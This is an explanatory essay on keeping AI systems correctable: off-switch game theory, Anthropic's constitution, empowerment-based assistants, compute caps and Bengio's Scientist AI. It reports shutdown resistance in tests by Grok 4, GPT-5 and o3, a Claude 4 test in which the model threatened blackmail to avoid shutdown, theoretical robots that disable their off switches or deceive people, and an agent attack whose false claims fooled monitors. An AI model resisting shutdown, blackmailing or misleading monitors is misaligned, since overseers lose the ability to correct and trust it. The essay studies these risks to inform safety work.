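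Any safety method can fail if the program contains a bad enough mistake, but this weakness matters more for an off switch because people need one mainly when something else has gone wrong. A switch that works only if the machine's goals and beliefs are sound is least reliable in those cases.

### A machine that has learned all it can

The household assistant could also lose its reason to defer without any mistake in its program. It might read its owner's messages and look through their photographs until it knew how they felt about the bicycle. It could then decide correctly by itself whether to sell it, for an average payoff of 6, the same as if it waited for an owner who never made mistakes. If the owner was wrong 5 per cent of the time, waiting would yield only 5.3.

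Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection in general terms. A machine that has learned everything it can about people's wishes has no further reason to defer to them, and one that expects to reach that point may avoid shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act on the result. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the machine learns only from the person's decision. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

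A machine that has correctly learned what people want does little harm by refusing to defer, since it will do what they want anyway. The danger is a machine that has finished learning and reached the wrong answer, which again is a problem with its starting beliefs. Arbital accepts that good enough starting beliefs would solve the problem, but reported in 2017 that every formal proposal for them had quickly failed. A more modest defence is that real machines will always have something left to learn, and that people can keep improving the machines' starting beliefs in the meantime. On that view, the game's reasoning could make machines safer for a time but does not guarantee safety.

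### When only the machine knows part of the story

In the original game, the person knows everything they need to make the right decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and shows that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code it has obtained is meant for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the results of running the code are as follows.

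| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On the old version, saying yes would yield −1 on average, so the person says no. On the new version, it would yield +2, so the person says yes. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

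The pair do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is the new version, and the average rises to 1.75. The assistant acts without asking half the time, even though this sometimes leaves the files undeleted when the person could have said no.

It would be better still if the assistant always told the person which code it has and then waited. The average would then be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also construct cases in which partly closing the gap, by giving the person more information or letting the machine send a few more messages, makes the machine defer less often.

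Full communication is realistic for one piece of code, but few users would have time to read the complete record of an AI agent that has taken hundreds of steps.

Thorstad is more hopeful about machines that care about people's wishes at all. He compares such a machine to a dog that would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something may be badly wrong, and a machine that gives weight to people's preferences should also treat disobedience itself as bad. This is a good answer to the claim that machines will generally resist shutdown. It helps less with a machine whose values have gone wrong, because such a machine may not give people's preferences enough weight.

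### Training a model to accept correction

The off-switch game describes an ideal decision-maker, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to that decision-maker's calculations. Developers can instead train a model directly to accept correction. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. They ask the models not to undermine the proper people's ability to adjust, retrain or shut them down.

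In the game, a machine defers because it is unsure. But Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to leave human oversight intact "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They explain that imperfect training could give a model bad values or false beliefs without the model knowing. They also want Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, so that it would still accept correction if it found their arguments unconvincing.

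They argue that little is lost if a model with good values lets people stop it, while being able to stop a model with bad values can prevent a disaster. A model with good values that resisted correction might do no harm, but its developers would have been lucky, since they cannot yet reliably check what values it has.

Claude may still object, and it may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, like a "conscientious objector". But it must not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent a legitimate shutdown. This duty does not extend to people who have stolen the model, or to Anthropic employees who bypass official procedures. The model may therefore have to judge who counts as legitimate, and a faulty model could get that wrong too.

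Askell and Carlsmith concede that they may be restricting a model that deserves more trust, and that their whole approach could be mistaken. They reject full submission because the model would then be only as good as the people in charge of it. A commenter on *Claude’s new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, says some acquaintances have the opposite worry. They think a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good, and they prefer what they describe as OpenAI's strategy of training models to follow orders. That strategy would remove one motive for resistance but offer less protection against a person who gives harmful orders.

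*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives some support to treating the acceptance of correction as a separate priority. It proves that a machine maximising a single running total of reward cannot meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every setting where it can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards. Askell and Carlsmith rank safety above Claude's other values, but they want the model to weigh all of these values together rather than apply the ranking mechanically.

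Other proposals would change what a system gains from staying on. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. The obvious risk is that it would switch itself off before doing anything useful. A large reward for shutting down made Carey's faulty machine stop safely, but it also made the sound one stop. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, trained simple game-playing agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Such an agent has less reason to resist shutdown, but it also passes up the longer run about half the time, however much more it could achieve. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting without better evidence that systems would resist shutdown when it matters.

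### What the shutdown tests found

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. In a 2025 test using a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter and colleagues, is the largest study so far, with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. In it, several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a simple task.

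The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary, Grok 4 and two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when they had not been told to allow shutdown. With an instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of trials when the instruction said shutdown took priority over everything else. An earlier report on OpenAI's models, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, had also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not end it.

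Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the models' resistance to unclear instructions. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they stated plainly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that it also disappeared when the researchers told models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case, so the result is good evidence against a survival motive.

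In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, some readers doubted that ambiguity was the whole explanation. One argued that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them reach their goal, but had not considered this reason enough to disobey an explicit order. Another replied that the case offered little evidence of a general drive to stay on, which is different from wanting to finish the current task.

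The two explanations are compatible. The instructions didn't make clear whether to finish or stop, and many models kept working, as Russell's coffee robot would. Whether a model resists to preserve itself or to complete its task makes little difference to the person trying to stop it. The cause matters more to developers, who can clarify an instruction by adding a sentence but would have to change the training to remove a drive.

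The tests are weak evidence about more dangerous situations. Thorstad points out that the models in Schlatter and colleagues' study were given only one kind of task, that resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. The models also date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

A clear instruction to allow shutdown may not be enough. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers commonly put a model's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Even a low rate of resistance matters when a company runs many agents at once, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

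## AI trained to increase what people can do

The machine in the off-switch game has to work out what its owner wants, and it becomes dangerous when it is confident and wrong. Some researchers would avoid this guesswork by rewarding an assistant for widening the range of things a person can do, whatever the person then chooses. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates several doors. If the robot guesses where somebody is going, it may open the wrong door. It does not need to guess if it opens every door that gives the person somewhere new to go. Opening a door too small for the person, or a second door into the same room, gives the person no new options.

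While off switches and overseers protect people's control over a machine, training AI to increase what people can do is meant to protect their control over everything else. Chin and colleagues thought the discussion of control should start with this second kind.

### Counting options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of such control in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. It is the greatest possible information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about the later state of the world:

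*E* = max [*H*(S) − *H*(S | A)]

*H*(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S before anyone knows the person's actions A, and *H*(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Somebody who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks a door to four more rooms, the person has 3 bits. A passenger in a faulty lift that stops at a random floor, whichever button they press, has no empowerment, however many floors there are.

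Now suppose that the open door blocks a corridor, so that a second person can reach only two rooms instead of four.

| | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 8 rooms, 3 bits |
| Second person | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 2 rooms, 1 bit |
| Sum | 4 bits | 4 bits |

An assistant that works only for the first person will open the door. One that adds up both people's bits scores the door's two positions equally, even though opening it takes away half of the second person's rooms.

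### Trials in simulated games

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a small grid, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When the person started in the centre, an assistant that increased their empowerment got them to the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal also succeeded every time when it had only two candidates, one of them correct. When every square was a candidate, it succeeded in half the trials. In the failures, it put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, so both stayed stuck until time ran out.

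When goal inference worked, it was faster than the empowering assistant, averaging 2.6 steps with two candidate goals compared with 4.8. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the possible goals are few and known.

The researchers then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a hard computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls but could not see the site. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so the program instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and gave the copilot a small bonus if they ended far apart. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus. The copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

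When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. It did this because a hovering craft can still reach many places, whereas landing gives up all but one of them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant in a more complicated game, the cooperative kitchen game Overcooked. The assistant helped a simulated cook, trained to imitate human players, rather than a real person. The researchers measured *effective empowerment*, which is how much influence the person's actual actions have, rather than the most influence they could have. This is easier to estimate from records of play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the method of Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen the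 gain was small, with 8.4 points compared with 6.0 for random actions.

### A coding assistant that leaves the decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but later depends on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix.

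Their method assumes that predictable text gives the programmer little influence. The researchers cut a program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the code that followed was, up to each possible length. They kept the longest piece that was still likely enough, and trained the assistant to suggest that piece and stop. The assistant might therefore finish the lines that read in a list of numbers, but leave the programmer to choose how to sort it. The training data were another AI model's attempted solutions to 4,138 contest problems, so the assistant learned what is predictable in a model's code rather than a person's.

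In simulations where an AI model took the programmer's place, the smallest assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. The researchers then had 18 people work on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the trained one and an untrained version of the same model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. The participants did not know which was which.

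| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures imply that people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the empowering assistant and 21 from the other, yet they preferred the empowering one, which wrote less for them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants people to keep making the decisions, though the study was small and used only contest problems. It mainly measured which assistant people preferred and their use of the suggestions, not whether they wrote better programs.

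Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents, which could take an action automatically whenever the person would predictably take it. This is riskier than finishing a line of code. A manager who approves 99 out of 100 invoices is very predictable, but the approval step exists to catch the one that should be rejected. An agent that approved invoices automatically would save the manager time but remove that check.

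### Helping one person at another's expense

The blocked corridor is a common problem in simulation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) used 400 small generated grids, each with a user, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant was not told to help. A bystander counted as disempowered if the assistant left them with less influence over where they ended up than an assistant that acted at random would have. The results show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much, because any loss counted.

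| What the assistant could do | Share of grids with a disempowered bystander: assistant empowers the user | Share of grids with a disempowered bystander: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander repeatedly, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way.

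Guessing the user's goal produced the worst results, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. The two methods differed clearly only for the two more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowering assistant froze bystanders less because its calculations assumed that bystanders would move at random. If so, bystanders benefited from a modelling shortcut, and a more accurate model might not protect them.

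The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their own goals less often. To calculate the sum, the assistant must also know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy street or office.

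### Counting everybody's power

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham want to build fairness into the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power by goals instead of information. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability that the person could achieve it, squares that probability and adds up the results. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the total. Squaring gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably achieve. Two outcomes that a person can choose with certainty give a total of 2, or 1 bit, whereas four outcomes with a 50 per cent chance each give a total of 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits.

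The robot then combines everyone's power into a single score, giving most weight to the people who have least. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a formula for this score from a list of fairness conditions. In the simplest version, someone with *b* bits of power contributes 2 to the power of −*b*, and the score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum. With the door shut, the two people in the earlier example contribute ¼ each, for a score of 1. With the door open, they contribute ⅛ and ½, and the score falls to about 0.68, so the robot keeps the door shut. If it could rehang the door so that it no longer blocked the corridor, the score would rise to about 1.42, so the robot has a reason to look for a solution that suits both people.

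The objective also covers people's future power, and it discourages the robot from giving them a lot of power now if that would leave them with very little later. The robot is meant to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the top one, in case the score leaves out something important.

This measure allows for people's limitations, which the original one ignores. Suppose a diner gets the dish they want 60 per cent of the time when offered six dishes, but only 28 per cent of the time when offered 20. The diner's power is about 1.1 bits with the short menu and 0.65 with the long one, even though the long menu has more states to reach. Similarly, in one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, if a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot asks them to confirm it once before acting.

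Their protection for the weakest has limits. In the simplest version, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can justify taking away somebody's last yes-or-no choice, but gains to two other people can. For example, the combined score improves if two people rise from 1 bit to 3 while a third falls from 1 to 0. Raising a parameter in the formula strengthens the protection, but it would have to rise from 1 to about 20 to rule out such a trade for the benefit of a million people. At that setting, the robot would attend to almost nobody except the least powerful. Someone has to choose the parameter's value, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that in large settings people may also dispute who counts as human.

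The more serious difficulty is that the robot may disable its own off switch. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it rates its help highly enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot would do these things only when they increase people's total power, so they may not be undesirable. This defence is weak because the robot calculates that power using its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking" in such models and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

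The objective has so far been tested only on a small scale. In one test, a simulated person was behind a locked door in a grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

### More options, little benefit

The original measure treats all distinguishable states alike. By that measure, a lamp with a million brightness settings gives its owner about 20 bits and a choice between two jobs gives only 1 bit, although no sensible assistant would put the lamp first.

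*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that high empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to whatever goal comes up, provided that the world has separate states, like the rooms, and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over them. The guarantee fails if the goals are uneven, or if the world has continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, because a state can then have unlimited empowerment and be almost useless for reaching a goal. Real life has continuous quantities, and people's goals are uneven, since most people care far more about their health than about the brightness of a lamp.

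Sometimes people are better off with fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and that an assistant should not discourage them from having one. Effective empowerment helps a little, because it depends on how people actually behave. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight. The couple's assistant would then learn that they want a family. But the robot then has to guess people's goals, which the method was meant to avoid, and it may guess wrong. Du and colleagues use empowerment more cautiously, as a small bonus added to an assistant's reward for the task.

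### Outside the small worlds

Calculating exactly how much a person can do soon becomes impossible as the number of steps grows. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 steps, and each may have several outcomes. All the larger experiments therefore use substitute measures, such as the spread of ten simulated landings or the predictability of code.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made the most progress on this problem. Its agent learns a set of skills, estimates how many distinguishable skills it could carry out from a given state, and seeks out states where that number is high. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements such as making tools, the agent reached seven or eight achievements per game without being rewarded for them. It collected materials, built shelters and killed enemies. The best earlier methods without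 outside rewards reached about 5.5 achievements.

That agent was maximising its own empowerment, not a person's, and resources and survival keep its options open. The result is a small-scale example of why it matters whose empowerment the reward measures. If an error credited an assistant with its user's gains, the assistant could end up hoarding resources and protecting itself. Myers and colleagues also note that changing just one sign in the formula yields an "assistant" that minimises a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

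The designers also had to decide what counted as influence. In Crafter they counted only the agent's possessions, because otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control its own hunger or injuries. An assistant for a real person would need a similar list covering money, health, friendships and much else, and it would have no reason to protect anything left off the list.

Only two of these experiments measured how the method worked with people. One had 20 participants in a landing game, and the other had 18 in a programming exercise. Neither involved a bystander, lasting dependence on the assistant or a decision with serious consequences. Heitzig and Potham call for trials with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

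There is already evidence of the problem outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that ordinary conversations have a meaningful potential to disempower users. According to the study, training assistants to please users in the short term may reduce what they can do in the long term. It recommends standard tests of whether assistants empower people. Such tests would have to run longer than the coding study, because people can say after 15 minutes which assistant they enjoyed using, but it may take months to find out whether they can still do the work without it.

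## The proposal to build AI tools and not autonomous general AI

An assistant trained to widen people's options still chooses its own actions, and people have to trust it to choose well. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on governments to stop companies from developing the most powerful systems of this kind, and on companies to build powerful tools instead. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI.

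### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Aguirre uses the three letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Autonomy* is strong if a system can carry out multi-step tasks without much supervision, or could easily be made to. *Generality* is strong if it handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for. *Intelligence* is strong if it matches human experts at the things it does best.

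A system with only one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence can remain a tool. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level, but it does only that job and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself, but it only drives. OpenAI's GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, but Aguirre rated it weak in both autonomy and intelligence. The missing properties help people keep control. They know roughly what a narrow system may do, they can ignore a passive one, and experts can correct a weak one. Aguirre does not call such systems safe, but he likens them to a chainsaw and a system with all three properties to a pet tiger.

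A system with all three properties could work out for itself how to reach a goal, even in fields its makers had not considered, and do it better than the people checking its work. It could therefore replace people entirely, and Aguirre thinks companies hope to sell it for that purpose.

The boundary between AI tools and autonomous general AI is hard to maintain. Aguirre concedes that developers who push one property very far tend to raise the others too. His definition of autonomy also covers any system that somebody could easily make autonomous, and a developer can turn a language model into an agent by adding a fairly simple program. By that definition, the best general models of 2026 are at or near the point where the three properties meet, and companies already sell them as agents. Aguirre warns that a type of system is exceedingly hard to withdraw once it is in wide use.

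### Why Aguirre expects control to fail

Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times faster than she does. Each of her working days would equal a hundred of theirs, or about five months. By the time she had read a report and replied, the staff would have finished the project and started others that depended on it.

A very capable system would do things that the person controlling it could not understand. Aguirre argues from the principle of requisite variety that a controller would need at least as many possible responses as the system has ways of varying. He compares a person in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's rules could require managers to do what the fern wants, but this would not change how they made cars.

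AI companies hope to use each generation of models to help control the next. Aguirre replies with a longer version of the fern story, in which the fern persuades a small child to look after it, the child writes instructions for an older child, and so on up to the head of the company. Each step may seem to work, but the result depends on whether the head of the company cares about ferns.

He says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". He chose "approaches" because the formal results have had less scrutiny than those of pure mathematics, and because a very different design might have provable safety properties.

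The comparison with the fern proves less than Aguirre wants. A controller needs much less variety to stop a system than to govern everything it does. A passenger can pull a train's emergency brake without knowing how the engine works, and the Chicago exchange's five-second pause in 2010 halted programs that no person could have followed. People can therefore control a system faster than themselves through automatic limits set beforehand, unless the system finds a way round them, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

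### The four measures

Aguirre builds his plan on computing power because it is easier to count and restrict than software. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

The first measure is *compute accounting*. A standards body would define how to count the operations behind a model, and developers would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 1,000 H100 chips, a common type in 2025, can together reach that speed. The count would include the operations used to prepare data and to train any larger model that generated training material. If a company used 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on the output of one that had taken 5 × 10²⁶, it would have to report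 slightly more than 5 × 10²⁶.

The second is a pair of caps on computation. No output of an AI system could depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, including training, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. No developer had reached the total cap by March 2025. A computer running at the maximum speed would reach it in about 116 days. The speed cap is meant to stop systems from thinking far faster than people. Aguirre roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to solve a set of puzzles at human pace.

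Chip makers could build enforcement into their hardware, much as phone makers let owners lock a stolen phone. A chip could stop after a set amount of work until a regulator or the manufacturer renewed its permission, so either could shut down the model by withholding permission. The chip's response time could also reveal its rough location. If it answers a signed message within a millisecond, it must be less than 150 kilometres from the sender, because light covers 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. To apply the caps worldwide, governments would need an agreement that included at least the United States and China.

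The third measure is *strict liability* for systems that combine all three properties. The developer would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if it had taken care, as the law already requires of people who keep wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the bill among themselves. If a court had placed OpenAI's research model in this group, Hugging Face could have claimed damages without proving that OpenAI was careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

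The fourth is a five-tier licensing system. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
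| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either cap | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He hopes to get these probabilities from mathematical proof. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, for example that a person can shut them down, and he expects AI to extend this to much larger programs. Until somebody can prove such properties of a whole model, the third tier will work much like a ban.

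### What the caps would miss

Aguirre chose his figures when developers were improving their models largely by using more computing power. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these advanced the state of the art, and a cap of 10²⁷ operations would not have stopped them.

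Kaplan's figure also shows a gap in the liability rule. Aguirre would exempt small models, setting the limit for "small" at no more than a tenth of the caps. If legislators chose 10²⁶, Anthropic could avoid strict liability for most of those models by reporting their size and keeping their running speed low, however autonomous and capable they were. Some might count as larger under Aguirre's accounting, which includes the computing used to produce their training data. But the exemption is based on the assumption that small models are weak, which is no longer true.

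The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁵ in two. A regulator would have to cut the cap tenfold about every 15 months to keep it at the same level of capability. The American think tank CNAS had earlier projected that the cost of training a model of given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, partly because hardware would also improve. Aguirre cited a slower rate of algorithmic improvement, 2.5-fold a year, and wrote that even this would soon make a fixed limit useless if it held for the most capable systems.

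The safety argument calls for lower compute thresholds, but officials have a reason to raise them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass that mark by the end of 2028. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that any such rule must either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. A small office with 300 models to examine will want a higher threshold.

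Agents can also gain ability after training. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power on a task. Aguirre's speed limit does not prevent this, because an agent can work at a tenth of the speed for ten times as long. His cap on total computation would still let a model trained with 10²⁶ operations use another 9 × 10²⁶, nine times as many, on a single answer.

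The best reply is that a cap on computing power was never meant to work alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap, and would rely on liability and licences for everything below it. He also presents the caps as a way to gain time. One advantage of measuring computing power over testing ability is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before there is a model to test.

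Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so restricting a company's total supply might slow it down even when its individual models are small. Aguirre's accounting would miss much of that research because it leaves out discarded trial models, which researchers use to find better algorithms. The accounting would also have to cover much more than the leading developers, which Epoch AI estimates together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

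On this evidence, regulators should use the size of a training run as an early signal to examine a model, and use the model's abilities to decide which rules apply. They should drop the liability exemption for small models.

### A predictor that has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero to build a powerful AI tool, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. The design, called Scientist AI, would be general and highly intelligent but have very little autonomy, in Aguirre's terms.

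Current language models first learn to imitate what people write, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. A model that imitates people may pick up their desire to survive and get their way, and a model rewarded for approval may learn to flatter or deceive. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

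In the first stage, the system rewrites the training material. If a web page contains the claim that a food supplement prevents colds, the system records only that the claim appeared on that page on a certain date. It treats measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs as facts. The system treats whether the supplement works as a separate, unobserved question and looks for the answer that best explains all the records.

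Suppose the system starts with a 20 per cent probability that the supplement works. It estimates that the page would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if this were true, and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because the page belongs to the seller. The claim then raises the probability only to 27 per cent:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

Next, a careful trial finds no benefit. The system expects that result 10 per cent of the time if the supplement works and 90 per cent of the time if it does not, so the probability falls to 4 per cent:

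0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.04

A model that had only learned to imitate such pages might repeat the claim. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as "the seller owns this page". The predictor estimates how likely each one is and combines the results. People can read these statements to see what an answer is based on.

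Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal based on what happens after the system gives an answer. A forecast of a fuel shortage, for example, could cause the shortage by making drivers rush to fill their tanks. If developers rewarded the system for forecasts that came true, training would favour alarming forecasts that made people panic. Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed collection of data. The data for a later version may include the panic as an event to explain, but developers never reward the system for it.

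### Checking agents with the predictor

The same predictor can act as a guardrail for another AI system. Before that system acts, ordinary software uses the predictor to estimate how likely a certain harm is with and without the action. The software blocks the action if it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. For example, a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block an action that raises the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, because the odds rise about tenfold. It would allow an action that raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, because the odds rise by only half. Designers would therefore need to set the limit separately for different harms.

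Such a check might have caught the Mythos 5 attack, which some of Anthropic's monitors missed because they treated the model's claim that its targets were simulated as true. Scientist AI would record only that the agent *wrote* that the systems were simulated, then weigh this against other evidence, such as replies from real servers.

Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the predictor itself is unlikely to become dangerous:

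probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training performance, before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

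They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. If a plot needed 20 approvals and the predictor had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly giving each one, the chance of it giving all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. Both expectations are based on argument rather than measurement.

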